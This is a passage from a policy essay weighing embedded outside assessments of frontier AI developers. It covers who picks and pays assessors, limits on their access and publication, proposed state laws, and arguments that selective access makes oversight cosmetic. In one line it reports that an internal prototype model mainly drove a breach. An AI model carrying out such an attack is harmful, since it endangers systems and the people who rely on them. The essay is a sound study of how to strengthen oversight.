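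These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

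The rule about staff contacts removes one of the main advantages of being on site. Braithwaite's inspectors learned most from the nurse or mine manager who took them aside, but an OpenAI employee can't do the same without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused.

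Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would have covered the summer's breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The public would learn nothing from Transluce about such a model, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

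*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessments of six weeks or four months leave long gaps in which a developer can train several models.

### Who picks, pays and dismisses the assessor

In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more honestly when the regulator assigned and paid them than when the polluter did. Frontier developers still make most of these choices themselves:

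| Arrangement | Who picks | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders; Anthropic provides the workplace and equipment | Anthropic or METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Accenture |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Ends after six weeks unless both sides renew it |
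| Advocate in the surveillance court | The judges | The court | The judges |

Accenture has the weakest claim to independence because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. American rules bar an accounting firm from most direct business relationships with a company it audits.

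California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would give the state a role in choosing which outside groups oversee AI developers. In the original version, the attorney general approves private bodies to certify developers and can withdraw approval from any body that loses its independence. Developers decide whether to seek certification and from which body. The bodies would probably rely on developers' fees, so they might compete to be lenient. Certified developers gain protection in some injury lawsuits, which gives them a reason to take part but weakens the one form of enforcement that ordinary people have.

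AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of auditors, set rules for their conduct and give people a way to report misconduct. This would make a dishonest auditor easier to identify, but the audited company would still choose and pay its auditor. A former employee of an auditing firm could use the reporting channel, but a member of the public who can't see the evidence would have little to report.

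Illinois has gone further with a law on outside audits of frontier developers. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a legal duty removes the option of having no auditor. But it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, because a company that can choose its auditor can look for an undemanding one and replace any that gives it a bad report.

Financial auditing offers a partial answer. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors has had to hire a listed American company's auditor. The company must also announce publicly when it changes auditors, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. An AI law could add a common fund to pay auditors, as in Gujarat. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a developer with $20bn in annual revenue would raise $2m a year, or about $330,000 for each member of a team of six. The state could then assign the team, and the developer could object only on grounds such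 as security or a conflict of interest.

### The case that partial access is enough

An evaluator can deter a developer from hiding things without seeing everything. Suppose a developer carries out ten large training runs a year and conceals a problem in three of them. An evaluator who examines two runs at random has a 53 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the three. If the developer can't predict which runs will be examined, it has a reason to behave well in all ten.

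Willing cooperation can also produce more than a legal demand, because a subpoena yields only the documents that someone knew to ask for. OpenAI's researchers explained to the Hugging Face investigators how they had assembled the data, and the company supplied more when the investigators noted gaps. Ayres and Braithwaite made the same argument for inspectors who are on good terms with a firm.

The terms on which outside reviewers publish can improve through repeated dealings. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In August, OpenAI could only redact non-public information and suggest other changes. By October, Anthropic had given up any veto and accepted that METR could dispute redactions in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers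 could publish, so public attention may also have helped.

The best safeguard in these agreements is the outside group's right to describe their limits. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right as essential. A developer can still refuse, but the refusal will be public, and a regulator or a journalist can ask why. An outside group that knows what it has not seen is much better placed than the uninformed group in Ayres and Braithwaite's model.

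### The case that it only looks like oversight

The calculation about training runs assumes that the evaluator picks at random, but OpenAI has chosen the run that METR will examine and must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the company picks the two runs, the chance of finding a concealed problem can fall from 53 per cent to zero, while the published report looks much the same. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes a similar objection in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

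Repeated dealings also work differently here than in tit-for-tat. An evaluator has no penalty to impose and loses its access if the developer ends the arrangement, so the prospect of future dealings puts pressure on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator values each year of access at 10, has a discount factor of 0.9 and thinks a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing access for good. Future access is worth 90, so publishing the report carries an expected loss of 18, or nearly two years of access. The evaluator would publish only if it valued the harsh wording at least that much. These numbers are invented, but the footnote in the Hugging Face report describes the same pressure.

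An evaluator's one form of retaliation is to leave and explain why. This could embarrass a company that has publicly promised independent assessment. But the evaluator can leave only once, and a company that wanted less scrutiny might accept the embarrassment and invite someone else.

Outside evaluators' findings also have no automatic consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions. The assessments may still persuade politicians that no law is needed. CNBC reported that Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". His White House accord relies on outside auditors that the companies choose.

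The Hugging Face investigation produced detailed and unflattering findings, which a purely cosmetic exercise would not have done. But the breach was already public, so the investigation didn't test whether outsiders could reveal something a developer wanted to hide. Partial access has proved useful for explaining incidents that a company has admitted. Its value for discovering incidents that a company hasn't admitted depends on whether evaluators can choose where to look, talk to staff privately and keep their access after a damaging report. The OpenAI agreements with published terms secure none of these.
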